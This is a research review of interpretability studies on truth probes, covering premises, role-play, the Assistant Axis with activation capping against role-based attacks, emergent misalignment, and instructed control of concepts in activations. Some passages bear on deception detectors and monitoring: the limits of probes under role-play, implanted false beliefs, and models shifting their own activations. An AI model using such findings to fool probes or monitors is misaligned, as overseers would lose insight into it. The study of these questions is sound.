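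The largest change from an edit was about ten percentage points. Rewording the premise from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the reading of supported hypotheses by about 25 points at layer 15, so the edit reproduced less than half the effect of a real denial. The logistic-regression direction had less influence than the other two, although all the edits had the same length. That fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means affects output more. The experiment compared the three probe directions only with one another, not with random vectors.

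### Accepting a premise or judging it

If a premise's position on the truth direction affects how the model represents later statements, it matters what determines that position. The model might represent a premise as true because the text asserts it, or it might rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true.

The results differed between the two datasets. On science, with probes trained on premises, E3 was close to 0 and E4 was about 1.2. An E4 above 1 means that denial pushed the reading in the opposite direction in some individual cases, but on average a denied premise left supported hypotheses at 0.52 to 0.60, slightly above the 0.50 they had with no premise. Denial therefore removed most of the premise's support, as it should if the model treats the text as true. On pictures, a denied premise still had roughly half to two thirds of the effect of an affirmed one.

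The second result may arise because any mention of children playing in water makes "The children are wet" seem more likely, whatever verdict follows. This explanation is simpler than the model ignoring the verdict in favour of its own estimate, and the model had no information about the picture from which to form one. Logistic regression trained on hypotheses alone gave an even odder result, rating supported hypotheses at 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.75 after a denied one. Many labels in this dataset can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, so the probe may have learned some of those patterns instead of truth.

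Training also seems to matter. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo distinguished affirmed from denied premises more sharply than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to treat earlier assertions as true, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question with a much stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They put false claims in the system prompt, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and used the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim. The model then generally relied on the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless the claim was blatantly false. But it often dropped the claim when a second model argued against it, or when instructed to answer from common sense and first principles.

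That instruction is also added text, and it tells the model to set the claim aside, so a model that only follows its latest instruction would behave the same way. The evidence from activations does not have this weakness. Slocum and colleagues report that claims given in a prompt were represented internally in a different way from genuine knowledge. A model can apparently reason from a stated premise without encoding it as something it knows. If so, acceptance and judgment may both be present, and a probe's training text would determine which of them it detects. Schouten and colleagues propose looking for a set of directions that would separate the two.

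### Wrong examples and newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short facts such as "The salmon is a fish" and tested them on other kinds of text. How well the probes transferred depended heavily on the model. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked for four topics in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard. Still, some of the incoherence that Schouten and colleagues measured may be limited to weak models.

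In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. On one topic, probes on a copy of this model with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The structure therefore came from the trained model rather than from the probes. As a practical test, the team sampled trivia answers from the model, and 55% were correct. Among the 80% of answers that the probe accepted, 64% were correct.

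To test misleading context, Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before exam questions. Either all five answers were right, or the last three were wrong. The probes performed almost identically in both cases, and the researchers conclude that the probes detect whether the final answer is true, not whether the examples are.

This is consistent with the earlier finding about irrelevant premises. The examples answered other questions, so they gave no evidence about the final answer, and AUROC would not change if every answer shifted equally. Context on the same topic as the question is a harder test, and the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw over a conversation were on the topic being discussed.

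The probes also gave higher scores to answers supported by a supplied passage than to unsupported ones. For science questions, the supported answer is normally also true, so the result does not show whether the scores reflect the passage or the model's own knowledge.

### Why an unrelated falsehood may count as evidence

False sentences can affect what a model writes even if they don't change a probe's ranking. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

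Their explanation is that falsehoods tend to occur in the same texts. In a set of labelled news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label described something that did not happen. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. A model that infers whether a text is reliable can therefore predict the rest of it better.

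Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the benefit for an artificial language in which each text states two facts, either both correct or both random. If a share ρ of texts is correct and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second fact. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are correct and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a small transformer learned to separate true from false along a line. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

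On this account, an unrelated false premise is evidence that the source is unreliable, so a model has some reason to lower its estimate that the next statement is true. E2 counts any such change as an error. Gibberish might also suggest an unreliable source, though it is hard to see why it should change the estimate as much as a relevant fact.

### Relevant and irrelevant text compared

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) come closest to repeating the irrelevant-text test on newer models. They told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to write a completion that supported or refuted a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the one before a true completion. They then measured how much the passage rotated and lengthened the resulting vector. The vectors with and without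 the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and most alike in the middle layers.

Five kinds of irrelevant text served as a comparison, from random characters to passages about other statements. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, fact-checks of political claims turned the vector 12 to 21 degrees further than irrelevant text did, and passages that contradicted the models' knowledge turned it 12 to 22 degrees further. But in Llama, passages that agreed with that knowledge turned it up to 10 degrees less than irrelevant text did. In the two smaller models, relevant text differed from irrelevant text mostly by lengthening the vector. None of these changes consistently predicted how the output probabilities moved.

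The vector probably does not measure truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse its vectors both with and without the passage, leaving the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. These measurements therefore describe the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements before comparing them would make the measurements depend on the labels, because whatever is common to all supporting completions would cancel.

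## Does playing a role change what a model represents as true?

A role, unlike an earlier sentence, cannot be evidence about whether a statement is true. Telling a model to play Charles Darwin gives it a reason to write that light travels through an invisible aether, as physicists of his day believed, but no new information about light. If the model's truth representation depended only on the facts, the role would not change it.

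Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree. In January, Lampinen and colleagues reported that a conversation can reverse a model's factuality scores on the topic under discussion. In June, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black) reported that a model playing a historical character still represents a false claim as false when the character would have believed it.

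### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", and should have the same answer in any context. Topical questions concern the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). The team read the activation at the answer word, so they could fill in "yes" and then "no" and see how the model represented each, including the answer it would not have given.

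They trained the factuality probe on generic questions only. To summarise its readings, they added up how far the factual answer scored above the other one:

margin = Σ [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the logistic function, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the non-factual one. The table shows the calculation for two questions, using invented scores. In the study, "No" counts as the factual answer to both.

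| Question | "No" before | "Yes" before | Difference | "No" after | "Yes" after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | +3 | −2 | +5 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | +1 | −1 | +2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The combined margin for the two questions falls from 7 to 1. It stays positive even though the second question has reversed, so the team computed the margin separately for generic and topical questions. Because the margin is a sum, it also grows with the number of questions, so margins are comparable only within the same set of questions.

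A shift common to both answers doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift in one conversation, which lowered the scores of factual and non-factual answers alike. A general drift towards "Yes" also cancels out across each set of questions, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half of them. If a conversation added 4 to the score of every "Yes", the difference would rise by 4 for those questions and fall by 4 for the others.

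### Opposite day

The first test used a very short context in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model agrees, then answers two questions wrongly, saying that the largest US companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is bigger than the sun.

Without this context, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. The separation shrank substantially after the instruction and reversed after the two examples, so false answers to new science questions scored as more factual than true ones. Scores from a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern with more noise.

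The team did not conclude that the model had changed what it represents as true. A probe trained only on ordinary questions can't distinguish whether an answer is true from whether it is the right answer to give, because the two normally coincide. They differ on opposite day, and there the probe tracked whether the answer was the right one to give.

The remaining experiments used a probe trained on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so it had to find a direction that marked true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones. This training covers one kind of inversion, in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to answer falsely. The probe may still fail when a conversation gradually leads the model into false claims without such an instruction.

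### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The team then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. The team meant the second to provide less debatable answers, since the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute.

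In both conversations, the margin for topical questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The next table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
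| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly but still got 95% of general facts right. Its accuracy on questions about its own identity fell to 63%, perhaps because the model in the script had called itself a god. The effect therefore extended beyond chakras.

The generic questions serve as a control. They followed the same text as the topical questions, so added text alone cannot explain the reversal on topical questions. However, the team chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these same conversations, which favours stable results on those questions. This choice does not explain the overall pattern, because results were fairly similar in all later layers from around layers 24 to 26, where the probe could first read factuality reliably.

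The scores reversed in much the same way when the team kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies instead of using the scripted ones. An alternative probe that needs no labels did worse and often failed even on generic questions after a long conversation.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores began to reverse with every message, depending on which side the model was playing. These reversals suggest that playing the role did not lastingly change what the model treats as true.

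The team also tested a correction by adding one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its answers, and the scripted model then criticises its earlier claims. The topical margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. Surprisingly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

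The effect was much weaker when the user asked the model for a science-fiction story, which made the text openly fictional. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious changed them more, but still far less than the conversations did. Putting a claim into the context is evidently not enough to reverse its score.

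Within the Gemma 3 family, the 12B model showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B model, and the 4B model showed little change. The 4B model may be worse at using a long context. The team could not repeat the conversation tests on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any context, which left no reliable baseline.

Lampinen and colleagues explain the results as role-play, in which the representations change to fit the part that the conversation assigns to the model. The swings during the argument support this, as does the similar effect of scripts that Gemma had not written. But the team measured only factuality and did not measure which role the model was playing. They also tested only a few conversations, and they read the activation after the answer was already in place, which cannot show that the activation causes the answer.

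### How far a conversation moves a model from its usual role

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the role directly. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over responses that expressed it. They then defined an axis as

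v = m_assistant − m_roles

where m_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as its normal self, the helpful AI assistant, and m_roles is the average over the roles that it played fully. A high projection on v means that the model is close to its usual role.

Adding a vector along this axis changed how the models described themselves. Qwen normally gave its real name when it was prompted to be a debugger and asked for its name. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

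The team had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed near their usual role when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, with three different simulated users. The consciousness conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed is a philosophical discussion about AI, so it probably also moved Gemma away from its usual role, although they used a newer Gemma model.

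The model's position along the axis seems to depend heavily on the user's latest message. A numerical summary of that message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next response, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. The evidence is not decisive, because a user's latest message usually resembles the earlier ones, so the regression partly reflects the whole conversation.

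If the conclusion is right, it suggests another reason why generic facts stayed stable in Lampinen and colleagues' tests. Each test ended by asking the question in a new user message. Technical questions kept Lu and colleagues' models in their usual role, while demands to describe inner experience made them drift. A question about sound in a vacuum may therefore have brought Gemma back towards the assistant role, and a question about qualia may have kept it in the other role. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question could change the role. But the question about qualia cannot have produced the wrong scores by itself, since the scores on topical questions were correct without the conversation.

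The axis measures a role's distance from the assistant, not truth. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A role's position on the axis therefore doesn't show which false claims a model accepts when playing it.

Lu and colleagues also developed an intervention that could test the role-play explanation. Activation capping keeps the projection on the axis from falling below a chosen level τ:

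h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation with a projection of 2 gives min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. An activation with a projection of 6 does not change. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on four benchmarks. Researchers could apply the cap while replaying the chakras conversation. If the role causes the reversal, the topical margin should stay positive. If the margin still turned negative, the claims in the conversation might be affecting it in some other way, or the axis might not capture the relevant role.

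### Historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues assigned models the roles of 15 characters outright: ten real people, including Thucydides, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the tests on Qwen 3 8B.

With historical figures, we can say what a character should believe. For each figure, a language model wrote 120 claims that are now known to be false but that the character would probably have accepted, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that an aether transmits light but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both claims are false, a difference in how their scores change should reflect the character's beliefs rather than whether the claims are true.

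One way of assigning the role was a system prompt. According to the paper's main text, this was a bare statement of the form "You are Charles Darwin", but according to an appendix, it also set out the character's era, style of speech and limits of knowledge. The other way was to give the model up to 32 questions with first-person answers about birthplace, education and habits, which never named the character. With the system prompt, Llama always answered in character when asked who it was. With 32 biographical answers, it did so only 50% of the time, reliably for some famous people and never for some obscure ones.

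The team trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text, without any role. They applied it unchanged to the claims after each context and computed the protection gap,

gap = Δ_believed − Δ_rejected

where each Δ is the average change in probe score from the model without a role. A positive gap means that the role lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would believe by less than those of falsehoods the character would reject. The next table gives the changes at layer 30 of Llama, averaged over the 15 characters.

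| Claims | System prompt | 32 biographical answers |
|---|---|---|
| False, character would believe | −0.91 | −0.50 |
| False, character would reject | −1.88 | −1.38 |
| True, character would accept | −1.61 | −1.84 |
| True, unknown in character's time | −1.73 | −1.32 |
| Plainly true in any era | −2.38 | −3.26 |
| Plainly false in any era | −1.99 | −2.14 |

The gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97 for the system prompt and +0.88 for the biographical answers, and it was positive for all 15 characters in both cases. But scores fell for every kind of claim, including the falsehoods that the character would believe, so the role made these falsehoods look less false only relative to others.

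The effect was also one-sided. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores for modern truths that Darwin would have rejected, such as continental drift, and the scores for truths he would have accepted. A model that had adopted his view of the world should give lower scores to the truths he would have rejected.

### How much of the gap comes from the character

Much of the gap in Llama does not depend on the particular character. With biographical answers drawn at random from the other 14 characters, the gap was still +0.67, compared with +0.88 for the right biography. Neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica gave +0.33 or +0.36, depending on the source. The right identity therefore added only about 0.21 to the gap produced by a mix of old-fashioned biographies.

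Llama identified as the character 25% of the time with ten biographical answers and 50% of the time with 32, but the gap was +0.88 in both cases. This is further evidence that taking on the identity did not cause the gap, which should otherwise have grown. The biographies may instead have suggested the past in general, which makes outdated claims fit the context better.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that neutral facts and shuffled biographies do not reproduce the effect. This is more accurate for Qwen, where the right biographies gave a gap of +1.18 and shuffled ones gave −0.27. However, the controls were unstable in that model. Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia gave −0.16, while similar facts written by a language model gave −2.24, a difference larger than the effect under study.

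Another problem is that the probe was trained on plain text but used to score text in chat format. Sturgeon and colleagues report that such a probe still ranks true statements above false ones in Llama's deeper layers but does no better than chance in shallower ones. This makes the layer-30 figures in the table above less reliable. The latest version of the paper therefore gives the gaps at layer 56 of 80, which are +0.86 for the system prompt and +0.46 for the biographical answers, again positive for all 15 characters.

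Even where the ranking carries over, the change of format shifts all the scores by a constant. The team therefore prefers gaps to absolute values, since a gap is a difference between changes, so the constant cancels. The statement that a claim "remains false" under a role depends on absolute values, so it has weaker support than the gap.

### A common scale for the shifts

Raw probe scores have no natural unit. For models that they had fine-tuned, Sturgeon and colleagues also used a calibrated score,

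c = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

where s is the average probe score of the claims, and m_true and m_false are the same model's average scores for ordinary true and false statements. A value of 0 means that the claims look like ordinary falsehoods, and 1 means that they look like ordinary truths. The calibrated lift is c after an intervention minus c before it. If m_false is −4 and m_true is +4, a rise from −1.0 to −0.6 changes c from 0.375 to 0.425, a lift of 0.05.

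Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers written in character gave a lift of +0.05 for falsehoods the character would believe. These ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the character would accept. In raw units, the same kind of fine-tuning changed these falsehoods by −0.07. The sign differs because calibration uses reference points from the fine-tuned model, and those points had also moved. The protection gaps of +0.97 and +0.88 therefore cannot be compared with the +0.05 lift as if they measured the same thing.

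The team compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful much more generally. Llama models trained on bad medical advice showed a lift of +0.28 for false claims such as Holocaust denial and praise for dictators. These were the two categories with the largest effect, and the average over all 13 was about 0.11. The comparison also uses a different layer and different claims. Still, it shows that this method can detect a much larger shift than fine-tuning on a character produced.

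### Where the two studies differ

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so they do not contradict each other directly.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Probe training data | Answers to yes/no questions, with and without opposite day | True and false statements in plain text |
| What the probe scores | An answer given by the model | A declarative statement |
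| Context | Dialogue in which the model makes claims about the topic | The character's identity or biography |
| Metric | Factual minus non-factual answer | Change for believed falsehoods minus change for rejected ones |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. Larger Gemma models showed stronger reversals, but Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma model tested, showed none. The model family may still matter, because neither team ran its main test on the other's model.

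The metric explains only part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues' figures allow a rough equivalent of the margin, which compares truths the character would accept with falsehoods the character would believe. It is only rough because the two sets of claims are not matched pairs. At layer 30, the system prompt reduced the distance between the two sets by 1.61 − 0.91 = 0.70, and the biographical answers reduced it by 1.84 − 0.50 = 1.34. By this measure, the roles weakened the separation between true and false on matters where the character was wrong. The change looks too small for a reversal, since simple truths score around +2 at that layer and the lowest-scoring falsehoods score below −7.

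The probes may be measuring different things. Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads an answer in the model's own turn, where truth is easily confused with what is appropriate to say. Training the probe on opposite-day examples removes only some of that confusion. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe was trained on statements with no particular speaker, so it may be less sensitive to what the model should say next.

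Readout position may also matter, but its effect is untested because neither team scored the same claims at more than one position. Sturgeon and colleagues changed only the probe, and found a comparable protection gap with one trained on the model they had fine-tuned to play Darwin.

The kind of context seems the most likely explanation. The scores reversed only in the conversations, where the model played a role and had already made the relevant claims in that role. Sturgeon and colleagues' contexts gave the model a role but not the claims (a biography of Darwin doesn't mention the aether, for example), while Lampinen and colleagues' stories included the claims but gave the model either no role or a much weaker one. The story about a conscious model with the tested model's name fits this pattern, since it came closer to assigning a role than the story about the sun did and had a larger effect.

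### An experiment that could settle the question

The most informative experiment would vary the role and the claims separately in both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one context would assign the model the role of Darwin and discuss his habits. In a second, the model would defend the aether as Darwin over several turns. A third would present the same defence as an article the user pasted in, and a fourth would be an ordinary conversation about an unrelated subject. All four would be the same length.

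Researchers would first check that each of the two teams' probes still ranked ordinary facts correctly after the unrelated conversation. After each context, they would test the same claims as a yes/no question with each answer filled in, and as a pair of opposite statements, placed once in the user's turn and once in the assistant's. They would apply every probe to every version and compute the margin between the true and false members of each pair.

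If the scores reversed in both models, but only after the model had defended the aether as Darwin, the kind of context would explain the disagreement. If the yes/no probe reversed but the plain-text probe did not, in the same model and for the same claim, the difference between the probes would explain it. A reversal in Gemma alone would suggest that the disagreement comes from a difference between the models.

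The test should also include false claims that Darwin would have accepted but that never came up in the conversation, such as the claim that bad air causes disease. If defending the aether also reversed the scores for those claims, the model would have taken on more of the character's outlook. If only the scores for claims about the aether reversed, the model might just be staying consistent with what it had already written.

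### Belief and role-play

Both papers conclude that playing a role is not the same as believing, but from opposite findings. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what a truth probe reads. That reading changed only slightly, which they take as evidence that the model has not adopted the character's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reading did change, but they attribute this to role-play because it changed back so easily when the model switched sides.

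A truth probe's reading can change with the role a model is playing, as it did in the conversations, so a changed reading is not enough to show that the model's belief has changed. The reading may still be useful if it is checked against behaviour, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for their fine-tuned models. They had each model state a claim in character, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama models defended only 14% of the falsehoods that their characters would have believed, but 65% of the true statements. A model playing Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether in character, explaining that he was no physicist. Models were also somewhat more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores.

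Sturgeon and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree. A model may only say something, or it may also defend it, reason from it and represent it as true. They argue that this matters for deception detectors, because a model that contradicts itself in two contexts may not be lying in either. The context may have changed what it represents as true.

In an older hypothesis, similar to Ravfogel and colleagues' account of unreliable texts, Joshi et al. (2024) proposed that a model infers whether a truthful or untruthful kind of writer produced a text and represents that persona in its activations. A truth probe would then partly measure the persona, so a new role could change the probe's scores. The hypothesis explains a general loss of confidence under an unreliable speaker more easily than a reversal on one topic while other facts are unaffected.

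A model can also learn to tie a false claim to a role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. With the same fine-tuned weights, the model acted as though it believed the claim when a system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user.

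## Can a model shift a concept in its activations when told to?

Researchers can directly ask a model to shift a concept in its activations by telling it to think about one thing while it copies out another. The model writes the same text with and without the instruction, so the text cannot explain a difference in the activations. A role or a conversation also changes representations, but it changes what the model should write as well.

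### Thinking about one word while copying others

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Each prompt gave the model a sentence to copy and an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and told it either to think about the word while writing or not to think about it. The experiment measured activations, and "think" is only the prompt's wording.

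Lindsey computed a concept vector for each word by taking the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at the tokens of the copied sentence, using vectors for unrelated words as a baseline.

Every model had a stronger signal under "think" than under "don't think". In most models, the signal was above the baseline even under "don't think". The signal was uneven across the sentence, peaking at some tokens with no obvious pattern.

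The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In the older Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the last layer, which determines the next token. Lindsey compares this to an impulse to say the word. In the newer Opus 4.1, the signal had faded to the baseline by the last layer. One possible reason is that newer models are more certain of the next token, and its representation overwhelms the others. A later replication in other models gave this idea little support, as only two of these models showed a significant relationship between the layer where the concept faded and the layer where the model became confident.

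Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the mention alone cannot explain the gap. Lindsey tested whether negation could explain it by using statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These produced a much smaller gap or none. Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Apparently, the wording has to be about what the model itself should do.

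### The same test in open-weight models

In the replication, also from 2026, the gap appeared in all 14 models tested. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. They came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families and had between about 0.3 and 235 billion parameters.

Lindsey had noticed a larger gap in older and less capable Claude models. Raw cosines are hard to compare between models, so the replication divided each word's gap at its best layer by the gap's standard deviation across 50 sentences. On that scale, the gap showed no clear trend with model size in either Qwen or Gemma, although the replication tested only a few models from each family.

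The Gemma results were very noisy until the researchers centred the activations, because Gemma 3 has massive activations that dominate any cosine. Suppose the concept vector is (0, 0, 1), and the instruction changes an activation from (1000, 3, 0) to (1000, 3, 4). Its cosine with the concept vector rises only from 0 to 0.004. If the average activation is (1000, 2, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4), and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.97. In the replication, this average came from copying prompts that named no word to think about, so subtracting it could not remove the concept.

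### Attention tagging

Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism. Some attention heads probably attend a little to all earlier tokens, which would carry a trace of "aquariums" into the copied sentence whatever the instruction. The model may also compute how much attention a word deserves and store the result in that word's key. "Think about" would then tag the word as worth attending to, and "don't think about" as something to avoid.

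A small tag could have a large effect, because attention weights are exponential in the query-key score. If "aquariums" normally gets 1% of a head's attention, a tag that raises its score by 2.4 increases this to about 10%, and one that lowers its score by 1 reduces it to about 0.4%. Softmax weights are never exactly zero. On this account, some trace of the word should therefore remain under "don't think", as it did in most of the Claude models.

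The replication favors tagging over any ability of the model to monitor its own states, because the gap appeared even in the smallest models tested and did not grow with size. That evidence is indirect, and the mechanism remains untested. One test would be to copy only the keys at the word "aquariums" from a "think" run into a "don't think" run, then copy only the values in a separate run. If the tag is in the keys, copying them should restore most of the signal, and copying the values should restore little.

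### How much does a mention do?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured instructed shifts with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either at once or later. For each layer l, the team averaged over 1,000 texts how a small change in the activation h at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones:

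J_l = E[∂h_final / ∂h_l]

They then multiplied an activation by J_l and converted the result into word scores, just as the model does with its final activation.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, the top words at the same place included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither number is in the prompt, so copying a tagged word through attention cannot fully explain this. The order of the layers suggests that the model did the calculation while copying the sentence, though it could also have computed part of the result while processing the instruction.

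The team then counted how often the target word reached the top of the list. Without instruction, it almost never did. When the model was told to focus on the target, the word reached the top in a substantial share of trials, and that share tended to rise with model size. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant gave a lower but nonzero rate.

For the fruit and arithmetic tasks, however, naming the target somewhere in the prompt worked almost as well as an instruction to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target produced roughly the same rate as mentioning it, while calling the target irrelevant produced a much lower rate. The wording of an instruction can therefore matter as much as whether it is positive or negative.

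Different measures may explain why this looks inconsistent with Lindsey's gap between "think" and "don't think". Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the target was the top word at any layer and any copied token, so a single peak was enough, and a stronger or longer signal could not raise the count. Lindsey averaged the signal over the sentence, so strength and duration both affected the result. A mention may be enough to make the concept appear somewhere, while an instruction may make it stronger or last longer.

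A question can have a similar effect without naming anything to think about. Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same passage. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model was processing the passage. When the model only had to predict the next word, "past" never appeared, although the model still used the passage's tense correctly in its prediction.

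### Turning a concept up, down and off

The broadest measurements come from Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, who tested 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The models copied 50 sentences with instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. For each concept, the effect of an instruction was

d′ = (m_instruction − m_none) / s_none

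where m is the average projection on the concept vector and s_none is the standard deviation across sentences without an instruction. The table shows five of the models. In the "Do not think" column, a positive number means that the concept fell below its level without an instruction. "Intensity" is the rank correlation between a requested level from 1 to 4 and the level in the activations. "Timing" shows how well the model confined the concept to the requested part of the sentence.

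| Model | Think, d′ | Do not think, d′ | Intensity | Timing, d′ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 | 4.97 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 11.28 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 3.32 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 3.99 | 0.35 |

Models could raise a concept by many standard deviations, but mostly could not push it below its level when it isn't mentioned. Small positive values in the third column mean little, because Kowalski and colleagues reported the best layer for each model, which makes a positive result more likely by chance. The overall score combines six measures and ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. It did not depend on the number of parameters, and the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best score.

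The level under "do not think" seems to conflict with Lindsey's finding that some signal remains. Part of the reason is that a projection also depends on the length of the activation:

projection = ‖h‖ × cosine

In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine was above its usual level after "do not think", but the activations were shorter, so the projection ended up close to normal. As a hypothetical illustration, if the cosine rises from 0.10 to 0.12 while the length falls from 100 to 85, the projection changes only from 10 to 10.2. Whether the model suppressed the concept therefore depends on whether a probe uses the cosine or the projection.

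Models also had only coarse control over where the concept appeared. They placed it at the end of a sentence more reliably than at the beginning or in the middle, and none could confine it to a layer the prompt specified by number. The effect of "think" was strongest at punctuation and at small words such as "the", perhaps because copying those tokens leaves more of the activation free for other information.

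The effect also extends beyond copying. When Gemma 3 27B was told to think about an unrelated concept while factoring polynomials, the concept stayed above its usual level. The effect weakened as the problems became harder and accuracy without the instruction fell from 96% to 11%. On the hardest set, it was no longer clearly different from zero. The instruction did not make the answers less accurate.

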